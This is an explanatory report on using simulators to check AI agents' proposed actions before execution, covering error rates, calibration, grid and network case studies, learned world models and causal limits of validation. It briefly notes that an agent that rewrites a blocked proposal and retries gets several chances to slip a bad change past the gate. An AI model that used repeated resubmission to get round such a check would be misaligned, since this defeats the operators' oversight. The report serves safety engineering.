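# Checking AI agents' proposed actions in simulators of uncertain fidelity

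## What does it mean to check an agent's proposal in a simulator?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may reconfigure a router, steer a robot arm or order goods from a website, and some of these actions are hard to undo. A simulator check is a safeguard applied before the agent acts. The agent proposes an action, a simulator predicts its effects, and a rule allows the action only if the prediction meets a stated requirement. A simulator here is any program or model that makes such a prediction without touching the live system, the real system that approved actions affect.

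### The loop, step by step

Suppose an agent manages the two links between a pair of data centres. One link needs repair, and the agent (the proposer) suggests taking it out of service from 02:00 to 04:00. Software first copies the current state of the live network (which links are up, the routers' configurations and the traffic). The simulator applies the proposed change to that copy and predicts that the remaining link will peak at 82% of its capacity. The property under test is that this link stays at or below the operator's limit of 95% throughout the window. It holds in the simulation, so the verdict is a pass. A predicted peak of 97% would have been a fail, and without traffic data the check should abstain. A decision rule then uses the verdict to determine whether the change goes ahead, the gate blocks it, or a person decides.

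Alibaba has run a loop of this kind on its worldwide network since 2018, and *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form. Hoyan builds a base model every day from monitoring data on the network's topology, the configurations of more than 2,000 routers, and the observed routes and traffic. When a change plan arrives, Hoyan applies its commands to the base model, computes the resulting routing tables, sends the recorded traffic through them and adds up the load on every link, for which operators set thresholds. It outputs either "verified" or a set of concrete violations. Engineers write the high-risk plans and conventional automation submits the low-risk ones, but an LLM agent's plan could enter at the same point. Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%, a fall that Yuan and colleagues credit partly to Hoyan.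 These figures come from the system's developers, and because they are shares of incidents, they don't measure how often changes fail after passing the check.

Each step of the loop can fail on its own, starting with copying the state. About 54% of the inaccuracies that Alibaba's engineers identified between September 2022 and March 2023 came from the monitoring data, which had missing routes, an outdated topology or wrong traffic volumes. *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's approach to this problem, which is to store periodic snapshots plus every fast-changing event so that engineers can rebuild the network as it stood at any given second. One of the paper's motivating cases resembles the two-link example. At peak hours in 2022, a bundle of links dropped from 2,200 to 400 gigabits per second, the other links had too little room for the displaced traffic, and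 the network lost 3% of its packets for an hour and a half. Miao and colleagues fault earlier planning tools for leaving out the real configurations and the algorithm that reroutes traffic.

Choosing the property to check needs as much care as making the prediction. One Alibaba engineer wanted to move traffic for a list of addresses from one internet provider to another. Hoyan confirmed that this traffic would move, but it also predicted an overload, because a wrong keyword in the plan would have moved all other traffic of the same address type too. In another case, an operator forgot to require that all other routes stay the same, so the plan passed. Other routes then changed, and engineers had to roll the plan back. The simulator was not at fault, because the check did not cover those routes. Similarly, a plan that passes a check on link load may still cause intolerable delays.

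*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists simulation as one check alongside tests of syntax, policy and reachability, which don't require predicting traffic. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) checks only whether a command is valid as written, and if the verifier abstains, the command runs. That default is reasonable for a text search but poor for a command that affects a backbone link, so a system needs a separate rule for what to do when a check abstains.

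Someone also has to enforce the verdict. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, an industry manifesto, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want to separate the part that recommends an action from the part that executes it. In *Aether*, a system from Cisco and Swisscom, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) use LLM agents to plan and run the tests but leave final approval to a person. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends rolling out a change in stages, with a way to undo it, even after it passes. The software that blocks unsafe actions can also have bugs. In October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another, and Facebook (2021) explained that its audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

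### One action or a whole policy

Checking one action means simulating it from the system's current state to see whether it would break the property tonight. Developers also use simulators to test a policy, meaning an agent's whole rule for choosing actions, by letting the agent act in many simulated scenarios and counting the failures. If the link agent causes an overload on 3 of 1,000 simulated nights, the developer has estimated a failure rate over that mix of nights, but an operator cannot tell from that rate whether tonight's proposal would cause an overload.

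The two uses tolerate different errors. If the simulator overestimates load on some nights and underestimates it on others, those errors may largely cancel in a comparison of two agents, and the better agent may still rank higher. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) cites robotics work in which simulated rankings of policies correlated with real outcomes. When the check concerns a single action, there are no other errors to cancel against, so an underestimate of that night's load can let through an action that causes an outage.

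A sequence of actions can also be unsafe even if each action passes its own check. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports safety violations later in a task even where the predictions for individual steps were accurate. For example, the link agent's repair might pass a check at 02:00 that covers only the planned two hours, and a large backup might pass another at 03:00. At 04:00, the agent could then find that the repair is running late and the morning traffic is building.

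A middle case is to check one action against many conditions. Hoyan can test whether a property holds when any combination of up to k routers or links fails. With k set to 1, the proposal in the two-link example fails the test, because with one link out the other has no backup. An operator who insisted on that requirement could never repair either link.

### Four kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in how much of their behaviour people write down and how much comes from data.

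In an engineered simulator, people write the rules. For the two links, these are the routing protocols, the capacities and the addition of flows. Data only sets the starting state. The rules can contain mistakes, but an engineer can find the line where each one occurs.

A calibrated simulator keeps that engineered structure but fits some of its parameters to measurements of the real system. In the two-link example, a fitted parameter might set how far short bursts of traffic rise above the five-minute average. *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) describes a fibre-network example in which some agents use a digital twin, a simulator of one particular system that is kept up to date with fresh measurements. Engineers have calibrated this twin for controlling the network. Other agents use an emulation that produces only simulated measurements and never re-synchronises with the live network.

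An LLM can also write the simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators for language-model agents, distinguishes an LLM that acts as the simulator from one that only writes it. In the second case, the LLM writes a program, and running the program produces the prediction. Such a simulator draws on data indirectly, through what the LLM learned about networks in training, the prompt, and error messages from failed runs. The error messages help get the code running but don't show whether it matches this operator's network.

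A learned world model gets its dynamics from data, typically records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Li and colleagues describe one project that collected 1.06 million action sequences from the real web, and another that had an LLM invent more than 90,000 transitions without access to any real environment, so the training data can itself be another model's guesses. An LLM can also serve as a world model through prompting alone. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that, before it clicks "Purchase", asks for a prediction of the next page and revises its plan if the prediction contains an unintended charge.

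One system can mix these kinds. To predict whether a network will keep its promised service under a given traffic load, Aether offers a packet-level simulation and a faster neural network that predicts performance from topology and traffic. Both produce the same form of verdict, but the reasons for believing it differ. Oefinger and colleagues argue that engineers can measure the gap between an engineered simulator and reality against reference data, whereas a generative world model produces futures for which no recording exists. They overstate the point somewhat, since the highest evidence level they propose for such models requires a measured correlation with real outcomes.

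### Verdicts and error rates

The two central definitions come from Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, who paired simulated with physical trials in a smart home. Fix one property and one mix of proposals. Let S be the simulator's verdict on a proposal and L the verdict from measurements on the live system, each of them pass, fail or abstain. Then:

- Verdict fidelity = Pr[S = L], over cases where neither side abstains.
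- False clearance risk = Pr[L = fail | S = pass], over the same cases.
- Coverage = Pr[S ≠ abstain], over all proposals.

A false clearance is a single case where S = pass and L = fail. As a hypothetical example, a simulator that never abstains checks a batch of 1,000 proposals, 50 of which would fail on the live system.

| | Would fail live | Would hold live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator passes | 10 | 912 | 922 |
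| Simulator blocks | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

With no abstentions, verdict fidelity equals accuracy, which is (912 + 40)/1,000, or 95.2%. It is the least useful number here, because a gate that passed every proposal would score 95.0%.

The false clearance risk, 10/922 or about 1.1%, is the relevant number for deciding whether to carry out a passed proposal. There are about 91 successes for each false clearance, so acting on passes is worthwhile as long as one failure does less than about 91 times as much harm as a success does good. The number of proposals carried out also matters. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a backbone whose operator performs more than a million operations a year, checks by simulation that capacity exceeds demand, and involves people in under 0.5% of cases. At 1.1%, a million passes would produce about 11,000 failures. The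 operator reports no major incidents, so its real rate must be far lower or most of its failures must do little harm.

Whether to install the check depends on the whole table. The check prevents 40 failures but also blocks 38 sound proposals, so a person who reviews the 78 blocked cases will find nearly half of them harmless. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) examine the same tradeoff when GPT-4 judges block-stacking plans. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones, so 100 checks prevented seven bad executions. Of the plans it accepted, 41% were invalid, compared with 45% with no check.

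How much freedom to give the agent depends instead on the share of bad proposals that get through, which is 20% (10 of 50). An agent that rewrites a blocked proposal and tries again gets several chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, a bad change would get through within three attempts about half the time.

The false clearance risk also moves with the proposer. Write p for the share of bad proposals, m for the share of those that pass, and b for the share of good proposals that the check blocks:

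False clearance risk = mp / (mp + (1 − b)(1 − p))

The false clearance risk is the 1.1% above when m = 20%, b = 4% and p = 5%. If a worse agent raises p to 20%, the same simulator has a false clearance risk of 5.0%. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat each measured value as valid only for the conditions that produced it.

Operators see only the top row of the table in ordinary operation. Blocked changes never run, so nobody learns which 38 were sound, and the 20% stays unknown unless someone deliberately runs some blocked changes where failure would do little harm.

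Abstention can make all of these figures look misleadingly good. Suppose the check abstains on 100 of the proposals it used to pass, 6 of them bad. Its false clearance risk falls to 4/822, about 0.5%, at a coverage of 90%. If the decision rule lets abstentions through, the same 10 bad changes reach the network as before. A check that passed only the twenty easiest proposals and abstained on the rest might show no false clearances, so coverage has to be reported alongside the risk.

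### What a pass rests on

Measuring these error rates requires outcomes from the live system. In the two-link example, the predicted peak of 82% is 13 percentage points below the limit of 95%. If real peaks never exceed simulated ones by more than 10 points, the remaining link will reach 92% at most, and the pass is correct. If the difference can reach 15 points, the link could reach 97%, which is over the limit. An operator who has never measured the simulator's error cannot tell which case applies or how far to trust the pass.

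Alibaba compares simulated with monitored link loads every day and investigates large differences, such as those above 10% of a link's bandwidth. This checks the simulator against the network as it runs now, but a verdict on a proposal is about the network after a change. Samani and Atkeson accept a simulator as a reference only after someone has characterised its error on the property of interest against real outcomes. An error measured for link load does not apply to packet delay, and one measured with both links up may not hold when one is down.

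## How do calibrated and learned simulators go wrong?

In the two-link example, the simulator predicts that the remaining link will peak at 82% of its capacity. If the real peak is 97%, the error could come from any of five sources.

| Source of error | How it could arise in the two-link example |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The allowance for short bursts of traffic comes from a quiet month and is too small |
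| Wrong structure | The simulator leaves out the software that reroutes traffic when a link is down |
| Stale or incomplete state | The copy of the network misses a large backup that began ten minutes ago |
| Unmodelled timing | The simulator computes the load after routing has settled, but the peak comes while the routers are still updating |
| Error that feeds on itself | Each five-minute step of a two-hour prediction starts from the slightly wrong load that the previous step produced |

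The gap is 15 points in every case, but the repair depends on the cause. Refitting the burst allowance corrects a wrong parameter. If the rerouting software is missing from the simulator, refitting only hides the fault, because a larger allowance may match the recorded nights and then fail on the first night when the software moves traffic differently.

### Telling a wrong parameter from a wrong structure

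Engineers often calibrate a simulator by trial and error and then use the fitted version as if it were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a correction for whatever the simulator still gets wrong at its best-fitting parameters. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes the relation as:

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is an observation made under conditions xᵢ, η(xᵢ, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, δ(xᵢ) is the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, and εᵢ is measurement noise. Repeating a measurement under the same conditions averages out the noise but not the discrepancy, which is the same each time.

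O'Hagan's example is a machine that turns effort x into work y. The simulator is a straight line, y = βx, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses more to friction as the effort grows, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An engineer who ignores this discrepancy and fits the line gets a slope that depends on where the measurements lie. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. More data reduces the estimate's uncertainty but doesn't correct its error. With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the true slope is more than six standard deviations away.

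Adding δ to the equation does not recover the slope either. For any slope at all, some discrepancy curve makes the sum match the machine exactly. Two of these combinations look like this:

| Effort | Real work | Slope 0.565 predicts | Discrepancy needed | Slope 0.65 predicts | Discrepancy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | +0.05 | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | −0.09 | 2.60 | −0.43 |
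| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | −0.39 | 3.90 | −0.90 |

If the measurements stop at an effort of 4, both combinations explain them equally well. The wrong slope needs smaller corrections, so a method that penalises large corrections will tend to select it. At an effort of 6, there are no measurements from which to learn the discrepancy, and the fitted line alone predicts 3.39 where the machine delivers 3.00. If a task needs at least 3.2, the simulator will approve an action that fails on the machine, which is a false clearance. Using the true slope without accounting for friction would give a worse prediction, 3.90, because the wrong slope partly compensates for the missing friction.

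Kennedy and O'Hagan's method represents the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve based on the assumption that similar conditions produce similar errors. Its uncertainty grows away from the data. O'Hagan finds that predictions within the range of the data are then good and improve with more data. Far outside that range, the curve provides no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction depends on the fitted simulator alone. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true slope only when they added realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. For this machine, that knowledge is that the friction loss is zero at zero effort and grows from there. An engineer could also measure at very low effort, where friction hardly matters, but choosing that experiment requires the same knowledge of how friction behaves, which the data cannot provide.

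A fitted simulator can be wrong even within the range of the data if the discrepancy is left out. O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. He fits a simulator with a slightly wrong cooling curve to 91 measurements from a period that includes the peak. The fitted simulator puts the peak temperature at 11.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08, but the true peak is 12.17. If the safety limit were 12.0, the simulator would give roughly a 97% chance of staying below it, but the object would exceed it.

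### The outage of 10 August 1996

A blackout on the power grid of western North America involved several of these errors at once. On a hot afternoon, a heavily loaded line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shut down. Its 1,300 megawatts shifted to other lines, and voltages fell. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to drop out one after another. Power started to swing back and forth across the region about once every four seconds. Just over a minute later the main lines to California disconnected, and the grid split into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power.

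Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, replayed these events in the model that the region's utilities used for planning. Power swings die out when their damping is positive and grow when it is negative. The model showed stable, well-damped swings. In the recordings, damping began near zero, fell to −2.66% as generators elsewhere raised their output, and reached −7.62% before the break-up. A planner who used this model to check the sequence beforehand would have wrongly concluded that the grid would survive it.

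A stale copy of the grid was not to blame, because Kosterev and colleagues had started the simulation from power flows measured just before the disturbance. They needed five changes to make it match:

- The long direct-current line to southern California had two terminals and simplified controls in the model. The real line had four, and as voltages fell its controls began to add to the swings. In the simulation the line carried constant power throughout.
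- The model left out automatic generation control, which told three large hydro plants to make up for the lost generators. Their extra power loaded the stressed lines further. Simulations of this kind usually omit it because it acts slowly.
- In the model, large steam plants raised their output as soon as the grid's frequency dropped. A real boiler can take minutes to respond. With this timing wrong, the simulated drop in frequency was only 60% of the recorded one.
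- Slow voltage controls at the hydro plants on the lower Columbia River had already been acting during the five minutes of low voltage, and the model did not include them.
- The model treated customers' demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. On that afternoon much of it came from the motors of air conditioners and irrigation pumps, which react differently to a falling voltage.

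With all five changes, the simulated damping went from 0% to −2.62% and then −6.35%, close to the recordings. Some of the changes have stronger evidence than others. Engineers could check the line's controls or the boilers against the equipment, but nobody could inspect millions of appliances to check the demand model. The engineers adjusted demand last, because the simulated swings were still dying out too readily. The new mix of motors may have been right, or it may have compensated for some other error, as the wrong slope did for the friction. In later slides for NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), Kosterev wrote that engineers can tune demand models to reproduce past events accurately, but that these models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

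### Grid models since then

*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that after the outage, the western grid's coordinating body required power plants to test their real performance and update the results every five years. This requirement suited large generators, whose behaviour changes slowly. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software determines within milliseconds how the plant reacts to a disturbance. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* points out that a configuration setting can cause such a plant to disconnect even when the equipment is under no physical strain.

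In May 2025, NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, sent the industry an alert titled *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*. Since 2016, major disturbances had unexpectedly cut the output of inverter-based plants by a total of about 15,000 megawatts. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

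Wrong parameters are part of the reason. NERC (2025) asked the owners of 150 plants which settings were active in the field and compared their answers with the same settings in the models that planners use for the whole grid.

| Setting | What it controls | Field value matches the grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | Whether the plant reacts to changes in grid frequency | 87% |
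| Gain when frequency is too low | How much the plant raises its output | 46% |
| Low-frequency threshold | How far frequency must fall before the plant reacts | 35% |
| Gain when frequency is too high | How much the plant lowers its output | 30% |

The percentages show how often the values differ but not by how much, so a planner cannot use them to estimate how wrong a simulated outcome will be. The field values also come from the owners, many of whom had to ask manufacturers or consultants for them. Some mismatches arise before planners receive any data. For the high-frequency gain, the model value that owners reported matched their own field value in only 44% of cases.

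Equipment settings can also change after a model has been shown to match them. NERC's alert warns owners that a firmware update may reset control parameters to factory defaults. A model that was correct when tested can therefore be wrong the next day, and the planner won't know unless the owner reports the change.

The alert recommends better models and more checking but carries no penalties. Binding rules followed in February 2026, when FERC, the US energy regulator, issued its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). At least once every 24 months, planners must compare their grid simulations, now including inverter-based plants, with the grid's actual behaviour. The order separates two tasks that correspond to the two ways of catching errors in the machine example. Validation compares simulated with measured behaviour, while verification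 uses design and settings documents to confirm that the model's structure and parameters represent the equipment. A model whose errors cancel out could pass validation and still fail verification.

The new rules require owners to supply detailed models that simulate fast electrical transients, but they exempt existing plants whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six regional grid operators objected that the simpler models are inadequate where there are many inverters. Their objection concerns the models' structure, so refitting the models would not address it. NERC replied that owners could build the missing models only through costly tests that would deliberately stress their plants and might endanger the grid. FERC kept the exemption and pointed to generic models as a substitute, so planners will simulate part of the grid with models built for similar equipment instead of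 the equipment itself.

### Errors in the copied state and in timing

The structural problem also occurs in computer networks. Two manufacturers can implement the same routing standard differently, so a simulator that follows the standard will predict routes that one manufacturer's routers don't choose. An earlier version of Alibaba's Hoyan, presented at the SIGCOMM networking conference in 2020, addressed this by comparing its predictions with the behaviour of live routers and correcting its model of each manufacturer's routers where the two differed. A router's choice of route is easier to check than a region's electricity demand, because engineers can read it in the routing table.

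Gaps in Hoyan's monitoring data can still cause errors after the vendor models are corrected, and refitting is the wrong response to these errors. If a missing route makes last night's prediction too low and an engineer raises the burst allowance to compensate, the allowance will be wrong on every night when the data is complete.

Learned world models have to infer the current state from observations, and they can lose information in the process. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from its camera. The model's internal state no longer contains the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. When the obstacle comes into view, a delay in carrying out commands leaves the robot too little time to stop. The model may have correctly predicted what would happen if the obstacle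 weren't there.

Training can encourage this kind of loss. Wang and colleagues note that a model that predicts reward may treat two histories as equivalent even though they differ in something that determines which action is safe. For instance, a warehouse robot's expected delivery time may be the same whether or not a person is standing behind the next shelf, so remembering the person would not help a model trained only to predict delivery times.

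The delay in the robot example and the slow boiler in 1996 are both timing errors. Such errors are easy to miss because the simulator may predict every event correctly and get only the order or overlap wrong. In the two-link example, both the old and the new routes may have enough room for the traffic. But the routers update one by one, so for a few seconds some follow the old routes while others follow the new ones, and the combined traffic may exceed the limit. A simulator that computes only the settled states before and after the change cannot show that peak, however accurate its parameters are.

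### Why one-step accuracy does not last

In a rollout, a simulator predicts far ahead by taking many short steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. Suppose a world model misplaces a robot's gripper by 1 millimetre at each step. If these errors all point the same way, the prediction is off by 20 millimetres after 20 steps. If every step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, as can happen when an object is tipping over, the total is 57 millimetres. If every step instead shrinks the existing error by 10%, as when a spring pulls the arm back into place, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. The one-step error is 1 millimetre in all three cases, so estimating the error at the end of a rollout also requires knowing whether the system magnifies or shrinks small errors.

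Engineered simulators accumulate error in this way too, but learned ones also make larger errors when their own output becomes an input unlike their training data. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik et al., 2026) describes this problem in a model called Ctrl-World, which takes the six most recent video frames and a series of planned arm positions and generates the next five frames from each of three cameras. During training, the six frames always come from real recordings, but during a rollout the model soon has only its own frames to work from. If one of them blurs the edge of a bowl, the next step starts from a blurred bowl, which never occurred in training, and the error at that step is larger than any test on real frames would suggest. Within seconds the bowl becomes a shapeless blob. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this, because they contain no flawed frames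 from which the model could learn to recover.

Bardhan and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own rollouts. Starting from one real observation, the model generates up to nine successive clips, so that errors build up as they would in use. It then generates 16 alternative continuations from that point, and training favours those closest to the real recording. On rollouts of about 11 seconds, a standard measure of perceptual error fell by 14% for the external cameras, and the retrained model beat the original on about 98% of the test recordings. Much of the benefit may come from training on its own flawed frames, because a simpler method that also used self-generated frames, but trained the model directly to reproduce the recording, scored almost as well.

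Both versions still got worse as the rollout went on. Checking a ten-second manipulation therefore requires measuring the model's error over ten seconds of its own output, and a one-step score is not a substitute.

### Realistic images and correct responses to actions

The scores above measure how closely generated video resembles recorded video, but a safety check depends on whether the predicted outcome changes correctly when the action changes. Imagine a world model that ignores its action input and always shows the gripper closing around a cup. If most recordings show successful grasps, its videos will look realistic and score well. But a safety check that uses this model will also approve a command that sends the gripper 5 centimetres to the left of the cup. A test would reveal the fault if it gave two different commands from the same starting scene and compared the predicted difference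 in outcomes with the real one.

Even when a model responds to actions, whole-image scores can obscure how well it does so, because most of the image is background that never moves. Bardhan and colleagues also scored the moving parts separately. On the external cameras, the original Ctrl-World scored 23.0 decibels over the full frame (higher means closer pixel agreement) but only 17.6 on the pixels showing the robot. Squared error per pixel was therefore roughly three and a half times as high in the part of the image that the action controls. The retrained model raised the robot score to 19.3, still well below the full-frame score.

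Better images may still improve judgements about actions. Bardhan and colleagues compared success in the world model with success on a real robot for three policies on three tasks. The correlation was 0.796 with the original model and 0.822 with the retrained one. A measure of how badly the model misranks policies fell from 0.053 to 0.006. Nine combinations of policy and task are too few to establish how much of this improvement came from the better video. The training also rewarded only visual similarity and did not explicitly penalise an object passing through a table.

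A useful model also doesn't need to produce images. Wang and colleagues cite MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of rewards and good moves, without reconstructing what the game would look like. Such a model can be excellent for its task and still leave out facts that matter for safety, because training preserved only what the reward depended on. Realistic video, by contrast, shows the cup, the table and the person nearby in such convincing detail that a reviewer may trust it even where the predicted motion is physically wrong.

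## Why is reproducing past data not enough?

People usually look for errors in a simulator with a history check, which tests whether the simulator reproduces recorded outcomes. For example, Alibaba compares simulated and monitored link loads daily, and US grid planners must compare their simulations with the grid's actual behaviour. A failed check means something is wrong with the simulator or its data. A simulator that passes may still be wrong about an agent's proposal, because the records contain only the actions that people chose, under the conditions in which they chose them.

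### Seeing an action and choosing it

Suppose the operators of the two links have taken one of them out of service for repairs on 50 nights, and the other stayed within its 95% limit every time. Before each repair, they phoned their largest customers and avoided any night with a big data transfer. One link can carry all the traffic on the 60% of nights without such a transfer, but not on the other 40%. The recorded success rate is therefore 100%, but an agent that took a link out on random nights would succeed only 60% of the time.

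The 100% is an observational prediction, which describes what usually follows the action in the records. The 60% is an interventional prediction, which describes what would follow if the agent chose the action. A safety check needs the interventional one. The records don't include the phone calls, so a world model trained on those records learns from 50 ordinary nights on which taking out a link did no harm. A check that relies on this model will pass the same action on a night with a big transfer.

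An engineered simulator that adds up the traffic would not learn this mistake from the records. If its copy of the network included the planned transfer, it would predict the overload. But checking the two simulators against the 50 repair nights can't reveal this advantage, because both predict those nights correctly.

Comparing simulators with past data can even favour the worse one. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2026) gives the example of a digital twin for one make of car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard, so hard braking nearly always works in the data, which doesn't record the pads' age. A twin that models only new pads therefore matches the data closely, while a twin that correctly covers the whole fleet looks less accurate.

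Brake-pad age is an unmeasured confounder here, a factor missing from the data that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Recording pad age would remove that confounder, but the drivers may also have been reacting to the weather. Randomising the choice would remove all confounding, but it would mean telling people with old pads to brake hard, or taking a network link out of service on busy nights. Confounding is also absent if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, which Cornish and colleagues consider reasonable for some low-level physics and engineering. A computer network comes closer to this than a hospital does, but only if the record is complete. Alibaba's monitoring data had missing routes and wrong traffic volumes.

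### Actions that the data hardly contain

Even if the operators had logged every planned transfer, so that the data included the confounder, the data would still contain no busy night with a link out. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A world model learns from the actions that earlier decision-makers, such as human drivers, took in each situation. When an agent proposes something they rarely or never did in that situation, the model has to extrapolate, and nobody has checked the result against reality. An agent that only repeated what the operators already do would seldom run into this gap, but it would add little.

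Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation, which is estimating how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains the standard method, which weights each record by how much more often the new policy would take the recorded action in that situation. If operators took a link out of service on 1 in 1,000 busy nights and the agent would do so on half of them, each of those rare records counts 500 times. A single lucky night can then dominate the estimate. If the operators never did it, there is no record to weight, so the method has to assume that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

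As sequences of actions get longer, past data quickly cover a smaller share of the possible ones. Cornish and colleagues worked with hourly records of 11,677 hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the doses of two treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, into 25 combinations. In 86% of the 46,708 patient-hours, the patient received none of the blood-pressure drugs, and the two rarest combinations occurred 145 times each. Four hours of treatment can follow 390,625 possible sequences. Even if every patient had received a different sequence, the records would contain only 3% of them.

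### What records can rule out

Cornish and colleagues define a twin as interventionally correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every starting state and every sequence of actions. It doesn't have to predict each individual outcome. They then ask whether records alone can establish that a twin meets this standard.

Suppose people took a certain action in 30% of cases, and it succeeded in 90% of those. The success rate that the action would have had over all cases is:

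0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × u

Here u, which nobody observed, is the success rate that the action would have had in the other 70% of cases, where people did something else. The action might always have worked in those cases or always have failed, and the records would be exactly the same. More records of the same kind would make the estimates of the 30% and the 90% more precise but provide no information about u. Records therefore cannot certify a twin without further assumptions, most commonly that there is no unmeasured confounding. Researchers in causal inference have long treated this as the fundamental problem of their field, but Cornish and colleagues find that it is less widely known among people who build digital twins.

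The records do limit the true success rate to between 27% (if u is 0) and 97% (if u is 1). The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They hold however strong the confounding is, so a twin that predicts a rate outside them must be wrong.

| Twin's predicted success rate | Compared with the 90% in the records | Compared with the bounds of 27% and 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 points too high | Refuted |
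| 90% | Exact match | Not refuted |
| 50% | 40 points too low | Not refuted |

The twin that predicts 50% may be right, and the one that matches the records exactly may be far off.

For a safety check, the upper bound matters most, because a twin is dangerous when it predicts too much success. The upper bound is 100% minus the recorded failures, which here are 3% of all cases, so a twin that predicted 95% would pass the test even if the true rate were 27%. In the two-link example, the operators chose their nights so carefully that no repair ever caused an overload. The upper bound there is 100%, so the records can't be used to show that even the most overconfident simulator is wrong.

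The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases in which people did not take the action, which is 70 points in the example. A tester can get narrower bounds by looking at a group of cases in which the action was common. If operators take a link out on 80% of the Sunday nights when a repair is due, the gap for those nights is only 20 points. Manski's original bounds work only for groups defined by what people knew before the first action. Cornish and colleagues extended them to groups that also depend on what happened along the way, such as patients whose blood pressure stayed low after the first dose. If a doctor followed the tested plan for two hours and then departed from it, the patient's readings up to that point determine whether the patient belongs to the group. The worst possible value then replaces the outcome that nobody saw. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can improve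 on these bounds from the records alone.

Extra assumptions narrow the bounds further. For example, assuming that the action would have succeeded in at least 60% of the untried cases raises the lower bound from 27% to 69%. Sensitivity analysis does this more systematically, by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced people's choices. Taufiq warns that it can be impossible to verify such a limit from the same data. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes five levels of validation that separate the causal claims that data can test from those that still depend on assumptions. Laudy accepts that the outcome of the action not taken remains unobserved.

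### A test on a simulator of the human body

Cornish and colleagues applied their bounds to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using sepsis records from one Boston hospital. They gave Pulse the starting data of real patients, simulated a fixed sequence of doses over up to four hours, and recorded quantities such as heart rate and blood sodium. This produced 26,115 simulated patient histories.

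They used 5% of the real patients to decide what to test and kept the other 95% for the tests. Each test covered one quantity, one sequence of doses and one group of patients, defined by sex, age and whether the quantity was above or below its median at each hour. They tested whether Pulse's average for the group was below the lower bound or above the upper one. They tested 1,442 such hypotheses and corrected for multiple testing to keep the chance of even one false rejection at 5% or less.

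The method rejected 85 of them. Manski's original bounds, which ignore what happened after the first dose, rejected 22 of 690. Sorting patients by their intermediate readings raised the share rejected from 3.2% to 5.9%. A less conservative statistical method rejected 281 instead of 85, but its error guarantee is only approximate.

The 85 rejections concerned nine quantities, led by chloride (24), sodium (21), potassium (13) and skin temperature (10). Pulse's predictions were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer can look for the cause of consistent errors like these, and a doctor can discount the affected outputs. The starting state may be part of the cause. Pulse accepts a patient's own heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but it uses default starting values for blood chemistry and skin temperature, and 83 of the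 85 rejections concerned quantities that start at defaults.

None of the 334 hypotheses about heart rate and breathing rate failed. Pulse may still predict those two quantities incorrectly, because a wrong prediction also passes if it falls between the bounds.

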